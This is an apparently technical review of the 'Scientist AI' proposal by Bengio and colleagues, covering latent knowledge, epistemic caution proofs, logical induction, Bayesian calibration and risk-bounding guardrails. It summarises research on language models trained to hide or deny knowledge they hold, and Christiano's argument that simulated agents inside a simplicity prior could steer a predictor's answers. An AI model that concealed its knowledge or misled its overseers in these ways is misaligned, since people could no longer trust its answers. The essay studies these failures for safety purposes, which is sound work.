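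Their other argument relies on the Explainer. The system has to state its latent reasoning in ordinary language, and its answer depends on the probabilities of the stated steps. The objective would penalise a rationale that merely looked good, because it would conflict with the answer it was supposed to support. This constrains how stated reasons relate to stated answers, but it does not cover knowledge that the network never puts into words. A human simulator could also give reasons that fit its conclusions.

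Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly mitigated the problem, because internal representations could hold beliefs that the Explainer cannot express as statements. They add that their separate safety argument, about hidden optimisers and coordinated errors, does not need a full solution. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of latent statements might drift. He had arguments against this possibility but could not completely rule it out.

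### The proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues treat their claims about meaning as assumptions to check in any actual system. To find out whether explanations really rely on latent facts, they suggest reading samples from the Explainer and comparing answers to "x is true" with answers to "someone asserted x". To check semantic coverage, they propose testing pairs of queries that differ only in this respect, paraphrases and translations that should leave an answer unchanged, and statements that imply or contradict each other. They would also test the factual form on kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as communication acts.

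These tests would catch a predictor that confuses assertion with truth or changes its answer with the wording. Most of them would not catch a human simulator, because a careful human reader also gives the same answer to a sentence and its translation. In the talk, Bengio suggests checking whether latent statements mean the same thing as they do when an ordinary language model interprets them. This check would reveal an eccentric meaning, but it would also miss a human simulator, because an ordinary language model learned its meanings from what people write.

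A more discriminating test would use cases where a measurement later showed that people were wrong. Developers could train the predictor on the raw laboratory data but withhold the results of trials in which widely recommended compounds failed, then check whether its answers match the data or the recommendations. This test would cover only mistakes that people have since discovered.

### Knowledge that models do not state

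Experiments on language models support the premise that a network can hold information its answers leave out. In Mallen and Belrose's study of "quirky" models, summarized in *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple classifiers recovered correct answers from internal activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes from such results that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

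Other researchers have planted knowledge in a model themselves and then tried to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Both questioning the model and analysing its internal activity revealed the word. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the team then trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it, for example by writing replies suited to a female user while denying that they know the user's gender. The techniques that did best in every setting supplied the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. In both studies the researchers could tell when they had found the secret because they already knew it, which isn't possible with a latent statement whose truth is unknown.

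The most encouraging result is that the strongest models mostly state the probability on which their other responses also seem to depend. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. The figure is over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. But the inferred belief itself comes from the model's outputs, so a human simulator that answered consistently would do just as well on this measure.

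## Proving that unwarranted confidence becomes rare

Even if the training target is right and statements keep their intended meanings, the predictor will differ somewhat from the posterior P_n at every stage of training. Bengio and colleagues prove that these differences lead to fewer and fewer answers with unwarranted confidence as training continues. The proof has two steps, and nearly all the difficulty is in its starting assumption.

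### The failure set

The proposition treats the predictor as a confidence classifier, which turns a probability close to 1 into "true", a probability close to 0 into "false" and anything else into "unknown". Definition 4.2 of the paper picks out the questions that get a confident verdict although the posterior is noticeably less sure. Write Q for the predictor's answer to a question and P_n for the posterior's answer to the same question, and choose a small number ρ. The question belongs to the failure set F_ρ if

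Q > 1 − ρ/2 and P_n < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 and P_n > ρ.

At ρ = 0.02, a failure is an answer above 99% when the posterior is below 98%, or an answer below 1% when the posterior is above 2%. An answer of 99.5% when the posterior is 98.5% is not a failure, because the posterior is still above 98%.

The definition needs this gap between its two thresholds. If both were 99%, any answer above 99% would count as a failure wherever the posterior was 99% or less. If the posterior were exactly 99% on a tenth of all questions, a predictor could answer 99.1% on those questions, then 99.01%, then 99.001%, and so on. Its answers would converge to the posterior, but it would fail on a tenth of all questions forever.

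The query distribution λ describes how likely different questions are to reach the deployed predictor. The failure mass λ(F_ρ) measures the size of the failure set as the probability that a question drawn from λ is a failure. A predictor has epistemic caution if, for every ρ, its failure mass falls to zero as training continues. For a system whose training has ended, the paper defines a finite version, (ρ, ε)-caution, which requires a failure mass of at most ε.

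### The proof

Assumption 4.13 is that the predictor converges to the posterior in probability over deployment questions. Let Q_t be the predictor after t units of training. The assumption is that some sequence of tolerances δ_t shrinks to zero while

λ(|Q_t − P_n| > δ_t) → 0.

The predictor gets ever closer to the posterior on an ever larger share of questions, but at any stage it may still be far off on the rest.

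By Proposition 4.14, such a predictor has epistemic caution. The first step of the proof is to show that every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2. Either Q_t is above 1 − ρ/2 and P_n is below 1 − ρ, or Q_t is below ρ/2 and P_n is above ρ, and in both cases the two differ by more than ρ/2. The failure mass is therefore no larger than the share of questions on which the predictor makes an error that large.

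The other step uses the assumption that the share of questions on which the predictor is off by more than δ_t goes to zero. Since δ_t shrinks to zero, it eventually drops below ρ/2. From then on, whenever the predictor is off by more than ρ/2, it is also off by more than δ_t. The share of questions with errors above ρ/2 therefore goes to zero, and so does the failure mass, which completes the proof.

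At ρ = 0.02, a failure requires an error of more than 0.01. If the predictor is within 0.005 of the posterior on all but 0.3% of questions, the failure mass is therefore at most 0.3%. The same bound holds at ρ = 0.01, where a failure is an answer above 99.5% with a posterior below 99%, or an answer below 0.5% with a posterior above 1%. The bound does not follow at ρ = 0.002, because an answer of 99.95% with a posterior of 99.6% is then a failure, although the error is only 0.0035.

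The proposition's wording is slightly inaccurate. According to it, there is a training time t at which the predictor has caution, but caution is defined for a whole course of training. The proof supports the more careful claim that, for any ρ and ε, the failure mass stays below ε from some point onward.

### What the assumption has to carry

Caution follows almost immediately from convergence, so the proposition is only as strong as the reasons to expect convergence. Those reasons come from the training objective J, whose only minimum is meant to be P_n. Bengio and colleagues also require that if a sequence of predictors brings J toward its minimum, its predictions approach P_n on each question. If training drives J to its minimum and λ stays fixed, Assumption 4.13 follows, because some finite list of questions makes up 99.9% of λ and the predictor eventually gets close to P_n on all of them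 at once. The same argument works for any share of λ below 100%.

Training may still fail to reach the minimum of J, even though there is only one. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent P_n, and training can stall well above the minimum. According to the paper, enough computation will close the gap. This is a reasonable hope, but the paper doesn't prove it.

The requirement that λ stay fixed also matters, because people who search for questions that the predictor answers overconfidently can keep finding failures, however rare these have become among ordinary questions. The paper does not cover adversarial queries.

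In another respect, Assumption 4.13 is stronger than caution requires. For example, whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7 is a mathematical fact, so an exact posterior gives that statement a probability of 0 or 1. A predictor that cannot do the calculation should answer 10%, which differs from the posterior by either 0.1 or 0.9. If 5% of users' questions depend on calculations it cannot do, it can't be within 0.005 of the posterior on as many as 99.7% of questions, even though none of its 10% answers is overconfident. The assumption effectively requires the predictor to complete nearly every calculation that users ask about, whereas caution only requires it to be close to the posterior when its own answer is confident.

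A predictor can be cautious without converging at all. If a developer capped every answer between 1% and 99%, the failure set at ρ = 0.02 would be empty from the start, but only because no answer could be confident enough to count as a failure, as with the forecaster who always says 50%. Assumption 4.13 rules this out wherever the posterior is confident, because the predictor has to follow the posterior there. We would learn more about real systems from a proof with a weaker assumption that allowed unfinished calculations but not uninformative caution.

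### Failures among confident answers

Someone who receives an answer of 99.5% wants to know how often answers like this one are unwarranted. The proposition bounds the share of failures among all questions instead, and this can be much smaller than their share among confident answers. With a failure mass of 0.3%, the worst cases are:

| Share of all answers that are confident | Share of confident answers that may be unwarranted |
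|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.3% | 100% |

The bottom row could describe a whole subject. If the posterior is never above 98% or below 2% on questions about, say, the motives of historical figures, then every confident answer to those questions is a failure at ρ = 0.02. The proposition still applies, so such answers become rare, but a user who receives one has no reason to trust it.

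The share of failures among confident answers goes to zero if the posterior is itself confident, with a small margin to spare, on some fixed share of questions. The predictor then keeps giving warranted confident answers while unwarranted ones become rare. The popular claim that the system can be trusted when it is confident therefore also depends on the questions people ask. A failure mass is hard to interpret without knowing what share of answers are confident.

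A warranted answer can also be false. Take 100,000 questions, of which 1,000 get an answer above 99%. With a failure mass of 0.3% of all questions, up to 300 of those answers may be failures, and all 300 may be false. The other 700 have a posterior of at least 98%, so about 14 more may be false even if the posterior is perfectly calibrated. More computation can eliminate the 300 failures, but it cannot correct the posterior's own errors. Bengio and colleagues compare the overconfidence that remains after finite training to the failure of well-established theories when experiments reach previously untested conditions.

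### How much computation it takes

The paper gives no rate for δ_t or for the failure mass. A rate alone would not be enough, because developers cannot observe the error without knowing P_n and so could not tell whether training had passed the required point.

One part of the error shrinks at a known rate. When the system answers using the Explainer, it averages over random draws of latent statements. In the earlier example of a laboratory report, each draw led to an answer of 80% (with probability 0.53) or 30%. The standard deviation of a single draw is about 25 percentage points, so the typical error of an average over K draws is about 25/√K points. Reducing it to half a point takes about 2,500 draws, and halving it again takes four times as many.

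Too few draws can also produce exactly the failures that the proposition is about. Suppose that all the evidence for a statement comes from one instrument, which has a 3% chance of being faulty. The statement has a probability of 99.9% if the instrument worked and 10% if it didn't, so the correct answer is

0.97 × 0.999 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.972.

A system that averages over 20 draws has a 54% chance of never drawing "the instrument was faulty". In that case it answers 99.9%, which is a failure at ρ = 0.02. With 1,000 draws, the chance of an answer above 99% is less than one in 10,000. In this example the network's probabilities are all correct. Any errors in them would add to the sampling error, and no comparable formula exists for those errors.

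### Statements the data settle

Proposition 4.16 concerns deducible statements, whose truth follows from the data. If the records give the weights of two samples as 3 and 4 grams, then "together they weigh more than 6 grams" is deducible, and its posterior probability is 1. According to the proposition, with enough data and computation, the probabilities the predictor assigns to such statements approach those under P_∞, the posterior after unlimited data.

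The proof combines two limits. The predictor approaches P_n as computation increases, and P_n approaches P_∞ as data increase, provided the data are informative. Bengio and colleagues define informative data as data that eventually reveal as much about the world's causal structure as all observable facts together would. The predictor's error rate then converges to that of P_∞, though it may rise temporarily.

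This result has the same weakness as Proposition 4.14. Its proof infers the first limit from J having a single minimum, without showing that training reaches that minimum. The result also requires the predictor to converge on every individual question, which is more than Assumption 4.13 provides. It covers few of the questions people care about, since most statements stay uncertain no matter how much data arrives.

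To cover the others, the paper uses statements about the posterior. Nobody can observe whether a company director intended to mislead investors, but "P_n gives this a probability below 30%" is a mathematical claim about the prior and the dataset. It is already true or false, and enough computation would show which. The predictor's uncertainty about such a claim therefore comes only from unfinished calculation.

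This could help users interpret an answer of 53%. If the predictor also gives 98% to the claim that the posterior lies between 50% and 56%, the evidence is probably balanced. If it gives that claim only 40%, the 53% is a guess that more computation may change. However, nobody can calculate P_n, so no training record can contain the right answer to such a claim. The same network produces both numbers, so whatever caused an error about the director may also distort its estimate of its own accuracy.

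### Decisions with a margin

A user's decision often depends only on whether a probability lies in some range. Claim 4.18 is that the predictor can support such decisions if the user leaves a margin for its error. Suppose its answer is within δ of the posterior on all but a share β of questions. Outside that share, an answer between ℓ + δ and h − δ implies that the posterior lies between ℓ and h.

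With δ = 0.005, a laboratory that only runs experiments with a posterior risk below 5% should require an answer below 4.5%. If it accepted any answer below 5%, it would approve an experiment with an answer of 4.7%, even though the posterior risk could be 5.2%.

The share β is again a share of all questions, so if β is 0.3% and only 1% of proposed experiments pass the test, up to 30% of those that pass may be too risky. A more basic problem is that a fixed margin doesn't work for small risks. With δ = 0.005, no answer can establish that the posterior risk is below 0.5%, because the answer would have to be below zero. For a threshold of one in a million, the error has to be smaller than one in a million.

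Small risks matter for the guardrail because it compares risks in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, 0.01% and 0.4% are nearly as far apart as 50% and 98%, yet a predictor could output 0.01% when the posterior is 0.4% and still be within 0.005 of it.

Claim 4.19, which combines the earlier results, is that the predictor is accurate, meaning that it approaches its target, covers the intended meanings of statements and has epistemic caution. Bengio and colleagues reserve "proposition" and "theorem" for formal results, and use "claim" for conclusions that rest partly on informal argument.

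| Result | Conclusion | Main premises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 4.14 | Unwarranted confidence becomes rare | Convergence to P_n on nearly all deployment questions | Proved from the premise |
| Proposition 4.16 | Verdicts on deducible statements approach those of P_∞ | Convergence on each question; informative data | Proved only if training converges |
| Claim 4.18 | Decisions about ranges are reliable with a margin | A known bound on the error; intended meanings | Simple arithmetic, but argued premises |
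| Claim 4.19 | The predictor is accurate | All of the above, plus semantic coverage | Argued |

### Logical induction

Convergence has been proved for one kind of reasoner. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The algorithm handles uncertainty like that in the π example, which standard probability theory doesn't allow because a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of any provable statement as of 1 + 1 = 2, however long the proof.

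The algorithm's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day a slow deductive process publishes more theorems, and traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares at the current prices. A trader exploits the market if its potential losses are bounded and its potential gains are not. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a program can buy one share a day. It risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and after that its total gain grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no reasonably efficient program) can exploit it.

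To build such a market, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the efficient traders, give each one limited budgets and combine them into a single trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Every day the algorithm sets prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, which these prices prevent.

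Calibration then follows from the criterion. The theorem covers any series of statements that a program can generate efficiently and that proofs will eventually settle. If infinitely many of them are priced between 79 and 81 cents on the day their turn comes, and the fraction of these that are true converges to a limit, that limit is between 79% and 81%. Otherwise a trader could profit. For example, if only 70% were true, a trader could sell a share in each one and make about 10 cents per sale on average, forever.

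The condition that the share settles down excludes some cases. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each block has its own extremely remote digit of π, and all the statements in the block are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. Someone who cannot calculate the digit should give each statement a probability of 50%. But each block is much larger than everything before it, so after a true block most of the statements so far are true, and after a false one most are false. The track record therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time, even though the probabilities are as good as they can be. In such cases the theorem only guarantees that the share keeps returning to the right range.

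A stronger result holds when the algorithm can observe whether earlier statements were true before it assigns a probability to the next one. Its average error then goes to zero even if the share of true statements keeps fluctuating. This result doesn't help with latent statements about the world, because nobody ever learns whether they were true.

Logical induction also has a better standard than P_n for unfinished calculations. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% until it can calculate the digit. Under Assumption 4.13, the same answer counts as an error of at least 0.1.

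But the algorithm comes with no usable convergence rates, partly because no general formula for them can be computed. If a computable formula gave, for any provable statement and any level of confidence, the day after which the price stays above that level, we could decide whether an arbitrary statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the statement is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below $1, so it eventually falls short of what the formula requires for a provable statement. But no program can decide provability in general, so the formula cannot exist. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

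This argument has little to do with markets, and it would also rule out a general formula for how much training a predictor needs before it recognises any given theorem. However, Bengio and colleagues limit the length of questions and allow errors on a small share of them, so a convergence rate for their proposition remains possible. Logical induction provably converges on statements that formal proofs can settle, but its algorithm is far too slow to use. Scientist AI is meant to run on real hardware and answer questions about the world, but its convergence is an assumption.

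### How closely networks approximate posteriors

Experiments can test whether neural networks approximate a posterior, but only on problems simple enough for the posterior to be known. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses tasks that have an exact formula for the posterior and far too many possible hypotheses for a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to memorise. Researchers can therefore compare the network's answers with Bayes' rule case by case. The paper points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so a network that merely uses good heuristics could look Bayesian there.

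The results on simple problems are encouraging. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises experiments by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers to infer hidden variables in several standard statistical models. The networks often matched or came close to slow, high-quality methods of sampling from the posterior, and often stayed close when the test data differed from the training data. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator on problems with only a few possible underlying distributions, deliberately using cases where the exact estimator makes sizeable errors. The transformer's answers were much closer to the exact estimator's than either was to the best achievable answers.

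Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, study Gaussian process regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves with error bars. They construct a transformer that approximates the posterior's predictions and bound its error in terms of the number of attention layers and the fineness of its output scale. The Scientist AI argument lacks this kind of rate. The construction shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

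A small average error is also weaker evidence that a predictor is cautious than it looks. If the average error is 0.001, up to 10% of answers can still be off by 0.01, which is enough for a failure at ρ = 0.02. To guarantee a failure mass of at most 0.3% from the average alone, the average error would have to be at most 0.00003. Real errors may be distributed more favorably than in this worst case, but small discrepancies matter because a difference of one percentage point at the confident end of the scale can decide whether an answer is a failure. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reviews an experiment that compared the Bayesian posterior with the results of ordinary network training. The two agreed to a first approximation, but smaller differences depended on the training settings. On problems with a known posterior, researchers could count failures directly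 and report them as a share of confident answers.

Scientist AI also has a harder learning problem than the networks in these experiments. Researchers can train those networks on thousands of datasets simulated from a simple prior, with the correct values of the hidden variables included. Scientist AI has to learn from one real dataset, with a prior over every theory that language and code can express and no correct values for its latent statements.

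## Checking the prior and the data behind the posterior

A predictor that matched P_n exactly would also repeat P_n's mistakes, so whether we should trust its answers depends on the prior and the records. Statisticians have long studied when these lead a Bayesian to the truth.

### Certain of being calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain, knowing the weather on all earlier days and deriving every forecast from a single prior over entire weather histories. According to that prior, each day's error (the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, minus the forecast) averages zero whatever happened before, so the forecaster expects the errors to cancel in the long run. For example, over 10,000 forecasts of 90%, the forecaster is almost sure that it will rain on between 89% and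 91% of the days.

This certainty comes entirely from the prior. Suppose the prior gives rain a 30% chance each day, independent of other days. If it rains on 600 of the first 1,000 days, the forecaster still says 30% and is still sure that the long-run frequency will be 30%. Dawid drew "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster gives long-run miscalibration a probability of zero and so can never treat a bad record as a reason to doubt the prior.

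Oakes (1985) showed that no choice of prior avoids the problem. A fixed prior determines the forecast for each day, given the weather so far. But the weather could depend on that forecast, so that the chance of rain is 50 points higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and 100% minus the forecast otherwise. It would then rain on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30% and on 10% of the days with a forecast of 90%. Real weather doesn't behave like this, but the example proves that every prior is badly calibrated in some possible world. (The randomised forecasters of Foster and Vohra avoid this problem because the weather cannot depend on the random draw that sets the forecast.) A guarantee of calibration therefore requires an assumption about the world.

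Dawid's theorem also relies on daily feedback, which a predictor no longer gets once its training has ended. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of landing heads, and someone has to forecast 1,000 tosses in advance. The correct forecast for each toss is 50%, even though the forecaster knows that the number of heads will be near 800 or near 200. The forecasts are therefore practically certain to be miscalibrated. Without feedback, correct forecasts are guaranteed to be calibrated only on average over all the worlds the prior allows. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the documentation of the statistics package Stan, uses "calibrated" in this sense, meaning that if the true value is drawn from the prior, 90% intervals contain it 90% of the time. But users live in only one of those worlds. The same problem arises with questions that share an unknown, such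 as how far to trust a whole scientific literature.

### When evidence overcomes the prior

A prior matters less as evidence accumulates, as long as it doesn't exclude anything that has a real chance of happening. This follows from a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two Bayesians assign different probabilities to the same endless series of observations, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, both are certain that their forecasts of the entire future will become arbitrarily close. If one of them starts with the true probabilities, the theorem implies that the other's forecasts approach the true chances.

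A prior that gives the correct theory a positive weight w meets this condition, because it gives every event at least w times its true probability. This also limits the Bayesian's total error. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for 50% and 6.6 bits for 1%. Over any series of observations, the Bayesian's total penalty is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the correct theory's. If that theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and the prior halves with each bit of a theory's length, the excess is never more than 1,000 bits. Forecasting 99% when the true chance is 50% adds about 2.3 bits to the penalty on average, so we should expect at most about 430 such mistakes, however long the series.

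This is a strong result, but it covers only forecasts whose outcomes enter the data. It does not apply to latent statements, or to a predictor that answers millions of questions from a fixed dataset. A theory that was correct about everything would also take far more than 1,000 bits.

Some reasonable-looking priors give the truth zero weight. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published an example in 1986. Someone measures a quantity many times with an instrument whose errors follow an unknown symmetric pattern, and starts from a broad prior over both the quantity and the patterns. For some error patterns, the estimate swings forever between two wrong values, one on each side of the true one. The prior gives every region of possibilities some weight, but it spreads that weight over a continuum, so each exact possibility gets zero.

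The failure cannot happen when the hypotheses form a list and the correct one has positive weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a theorem by Joseph Doob to show that the posterior then concentrates on the true hypothesis, if the observations are independent draws from it and no two hypotheses on the list are equivalent. The Scientist AI prior is over programs, which form a list, and the 2026 paper requires it to give every causal model a positive probability. This prior rules out the Diaconis–Freedman example, but only if a correct program is on the list.

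In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot objected to Bayesians' certainty that they will reach the truth ("orgulity" means pride). For example, an open-minded Bayesian who sees enough tails in a row comes to believe that the coin will always land tails from some toss onward, and doubts it again after a head. In some sequences, each run of tails is just long enough to restore the belief before another head comes up, so the Bayesian keeps returning to a false hypothesis forever. Belot showed that such failures are typical in a topological sense (the sequences on which the Bayesian succeeds form a negligible set), even though the Bayesian gives failure a probability of zero.

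Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues replied that this standard of typicality is too strict. By the same standard, the share of heads in a typical sequence swings between nearly 0% and nearly 100% forever, so anyone who expects frequencies to settle down would also count as immodest. Adam Elga replied instead that the certainty comes from countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who give up this rule can doubt that they will converge. The first reply seems right about topology, but it doesn't make the Bayesian's confidence evidence of convergence. If a predictor is confident that its posterior will converge to the truth, that confidence only reflects what its prior assumed.

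### Two wrong coin models

Suppose the prior allows only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 80% of the time, and makes them equally likely. The coin actually lands heads 55% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 40% model by 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.2, or 3. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, the odds are

3⁴⁵ / 2⁵⁵ ≈ 82,000 to 1.

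The posterior becomes certain of the 40% model, and more tosses only make it more certain.

The posterior settles on the model with the smaller relative entropy, which is the average number of extra bits the model needs per toss compared with the truth. This isn't always the model whose probability is closer to the coin's. At 55% heads, the 40% model is closer and also has the smaller relative entropy. The two models tie when the coin lands heads 61.3% of the time, so at 61% the posterior still settles on 40%, even though 80% is closer.

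A forecast of 40% for the next toss is only 15 points off, and it isn't confident. The confident errors appear in statements that depend on many tosses. The 40% model puts the chance of at least 500 heads in the next 1,000 tosses at about one in ten billion, when the true chance is about 99.9%. A predictor that copied this posterior would satisfy epistemic caution perfectly, because the posterior is just as confident.

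With other pairs of wrong models, the posterior never settles on one. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and a prior that allows only two models, biased equally in opposite directions. If the models give heads a probability of 80% and 20%, the odds between them depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds for the 80% model by 4. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 10⁶⁰ to 1 for one model. The posterior then puts nearly all its probability on that false model, and shifts it to the other after the surplus reverses.

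### What the 2026 paper assumes

Bengio and colleagues rule out these failures by requiring that at least one causal model in their class be correct, which means that conditioning the prior on it yields the true probabilities of everything, including which records end up in the dataset. To support this requirement, they cite the generality of language and code, and the Church–Turing thesis, which they say implies that every known scientific model is expressible.

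Under the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following definite rules. But the requirement needs something like the separate, stronger claim that nature itself follows a computable law. Known scientific models aren't enough to meet the requirement, since none of them gives exactly the right probability for everything.

Inexact models do little harm if the list contains better and better approximations. If the coin's true bias were a number no program could compute, a prior over all percentages with finitely many decimals would still produce forecasts that approach it. A more serious problem arises when the true theory has no short description. Suppose the simple theory "procedures of this type are safe" gives each procedure a 0.1% chance of an accident, and the true theory adds an exception for humid rooms, where the chance is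 50%. If the exception takes 30 bits to state, the true theory starts about a billion times less probable than the simple one. Each accident in a humid room favours the true theory by a factor of 500, or about 9 bits, so it takes four accidents before the posterior gives it the higher probability. Although the true theory was on the list from the start, the posterior still put the risk in a humid room at about 0.1% just before the first accident, when it was really 50%.

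Quantum physics raises a different difficulty. The usual Bayesian method puts a joint distribution over all observed and unobserved quantities, and Gelman and Yao (2021) object that latent variables don't always exist. When electrons pass through two slits and nobody measures which slit each one uses, averaging the two single-slit patterns gives the wrong pattern on the screen. The 2026 framework gives every statement in its language a truth value, so the language must exclude statements such as "this electron went through the left slit". Excluding them seems feasible for known cases, but someone has to recognise that a statement is one of those cases.

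The paper also requires informative data, as in its result on deducible statements, but such data can still fit several models. Bengio noted in his early essay on a cautious Scientist AI that even unlimited observational data can be compatible with several causal models. For example, if people who take a supplement are healthier, the supplement may work, or healthy people may be more inclined to take it. An experiment would distinguish these explanations, but without one, the posterior odds between them remain equal to the prior odds. A guardrail depends on this kind of causal knowledge because it must estimate what would happen if the system released an answer.

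How records enter the dataset also matters. If 20 laboratories test a useless compound and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%, and a journal may publish only that result. The 2026 framework has variables for which statements get selected as records, so the posterior can in principle account for this. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate data selection from their analysis, in which someone curates the records so that the posterior has a particular effect once deployed. They think this would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident.

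Mechanisms must also be stable, meaning that every future variable must follow the same causal mechanism as some past variable, as when the same laws of physics apply today and tomorrow. This is plausible for physics but less so for how a market reacts to a forecast or a regulator to an accident, unless the model describes the reaction in terms of deeper causes that stay the same. Even then, the premise doesn't guarantee that anyone has observed the mechanism under the new conditions. For example, a spring obeys one law before and after it is overstretched, but records of light loads don't show what happens under heavy ones.

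Finally, the prior should be broad and neutral. Even in simple problems, no choice is obviously neutral. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under 1 cm, but if every volume up to 8 cm³ is equally likely, only an eighth do. Kass and Wasserman's *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* describes how Harold Jeffreys, who devised the best-known rules for such priors, stopped thinking that these priors uniquely represent ignorance and came to see them as a matter of convention.

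A preference for short descriptions has the same problem, because length depends on the language. If translating between two programming languages takes 100 bits, switching languages can change the prior odds between two theories by a factor of up to about 2¹⁰⁰ in either direction. Enough data outweighs any such factor, but only where the theories make different predictions. Bengio's essay suggests that an existing human theory could be described briefly by citing it, much like giving an entry number in an encyclopedia. This would make the system less likely to overlook theories that people have already proposed, but it would also favour established mistakes over corrections that nobody has written down.

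### Hypotheses that contain agents

Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* describes how a simplicity prior may favour hypotheses that contain agents who shape the predictions. A short program can simulate a universe with simple physical laws for an immense time, and some such universes would contain civilisations. Their inhabitants might realise that people elsewhere use simplicity priors for important decisions, and could then write symbols in some easily specified place. "Run these laws and read what appears there" is a short program, so it is a simple hypothesis about our data. The inhabitants would write symbols that matched our data until a prediction mattered to them, and then write whatever served their purposes.

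The honest program has to describe our physics and then locate our dataset in our universe, which also takes bits. Nobody knows which program is shorter. As with the two readings of a latent statement, a shorter hostile program would stay more probable however many records arrived, because both programs match them. P_n would then give the inhabitants' answer to the crucial question, and so would a predictor that had converged to P_n. An observed failure would discredit the hostile hypothesis afterwards, but a single wrong answer may be enough to cause the harm.

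Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If such a model dominated, they argue, people could detect it by querying the predictor's explanations. They also argue that the posterior would give a high probability to the harms the agent would cause, so the guardrail would withhold the answer. The argument about harms works for a saboteur inside our world, but not for Christiano's civilisation, whose inhabitants would write that the answer is safe. Detection is more promising, because a reader would notice the explanation "beings in another universe are writing these records" if the Explainer proposed it.

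The 2026 paper also predicts that only a small part of the space of causal models contains mechanisms for a complicated harmful plan. But under a simplicity prior, one short hostile program can outweigh an enormous number of longer harmless ones. Also penalising running time would be a more direct remedy, since simulating a universe takes vastly more computation than most honest explanations need. The 2026 paper doesn't do this. A real network may still be unable to represent the hostile programs, and its failure to reach P_n would then protect its users.

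### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

A guardrail can use the highest risk that any plausible theory assigns, instead of averaging over theories. The 2024 paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proves that this maximum bounds the true risk with high probability, even when the observations are not independent. The proof requires the correct theory to be among those considered, with positive prior weight.

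Let w now stand for the posterior probability of the true theory. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies w by p(z)/m(z), where p(z) is the probability the true theory gave to z, and m(z) is the average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. The reciprocal 1/w is therefore multiplied by m(z)/p(z). Since the true theory generates the observations, the average of this factor is

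Σ p(z) · m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over the observations that the true theory allows. On average, then, 1/w never rises. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. By the same reasoning, known as Ville's inequality, the chance that 1/w ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory therefore never falls below δ times its prior.

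To define "plausible", we rank the theories by posterior probability and choose a cutoff α. A theory is plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is plausible. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the true theory is plausible, the true risk cannot exceed the highest risk under any plausible theory.

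Suppose three theories remain and a laboratory accepts risks of up to 2%:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
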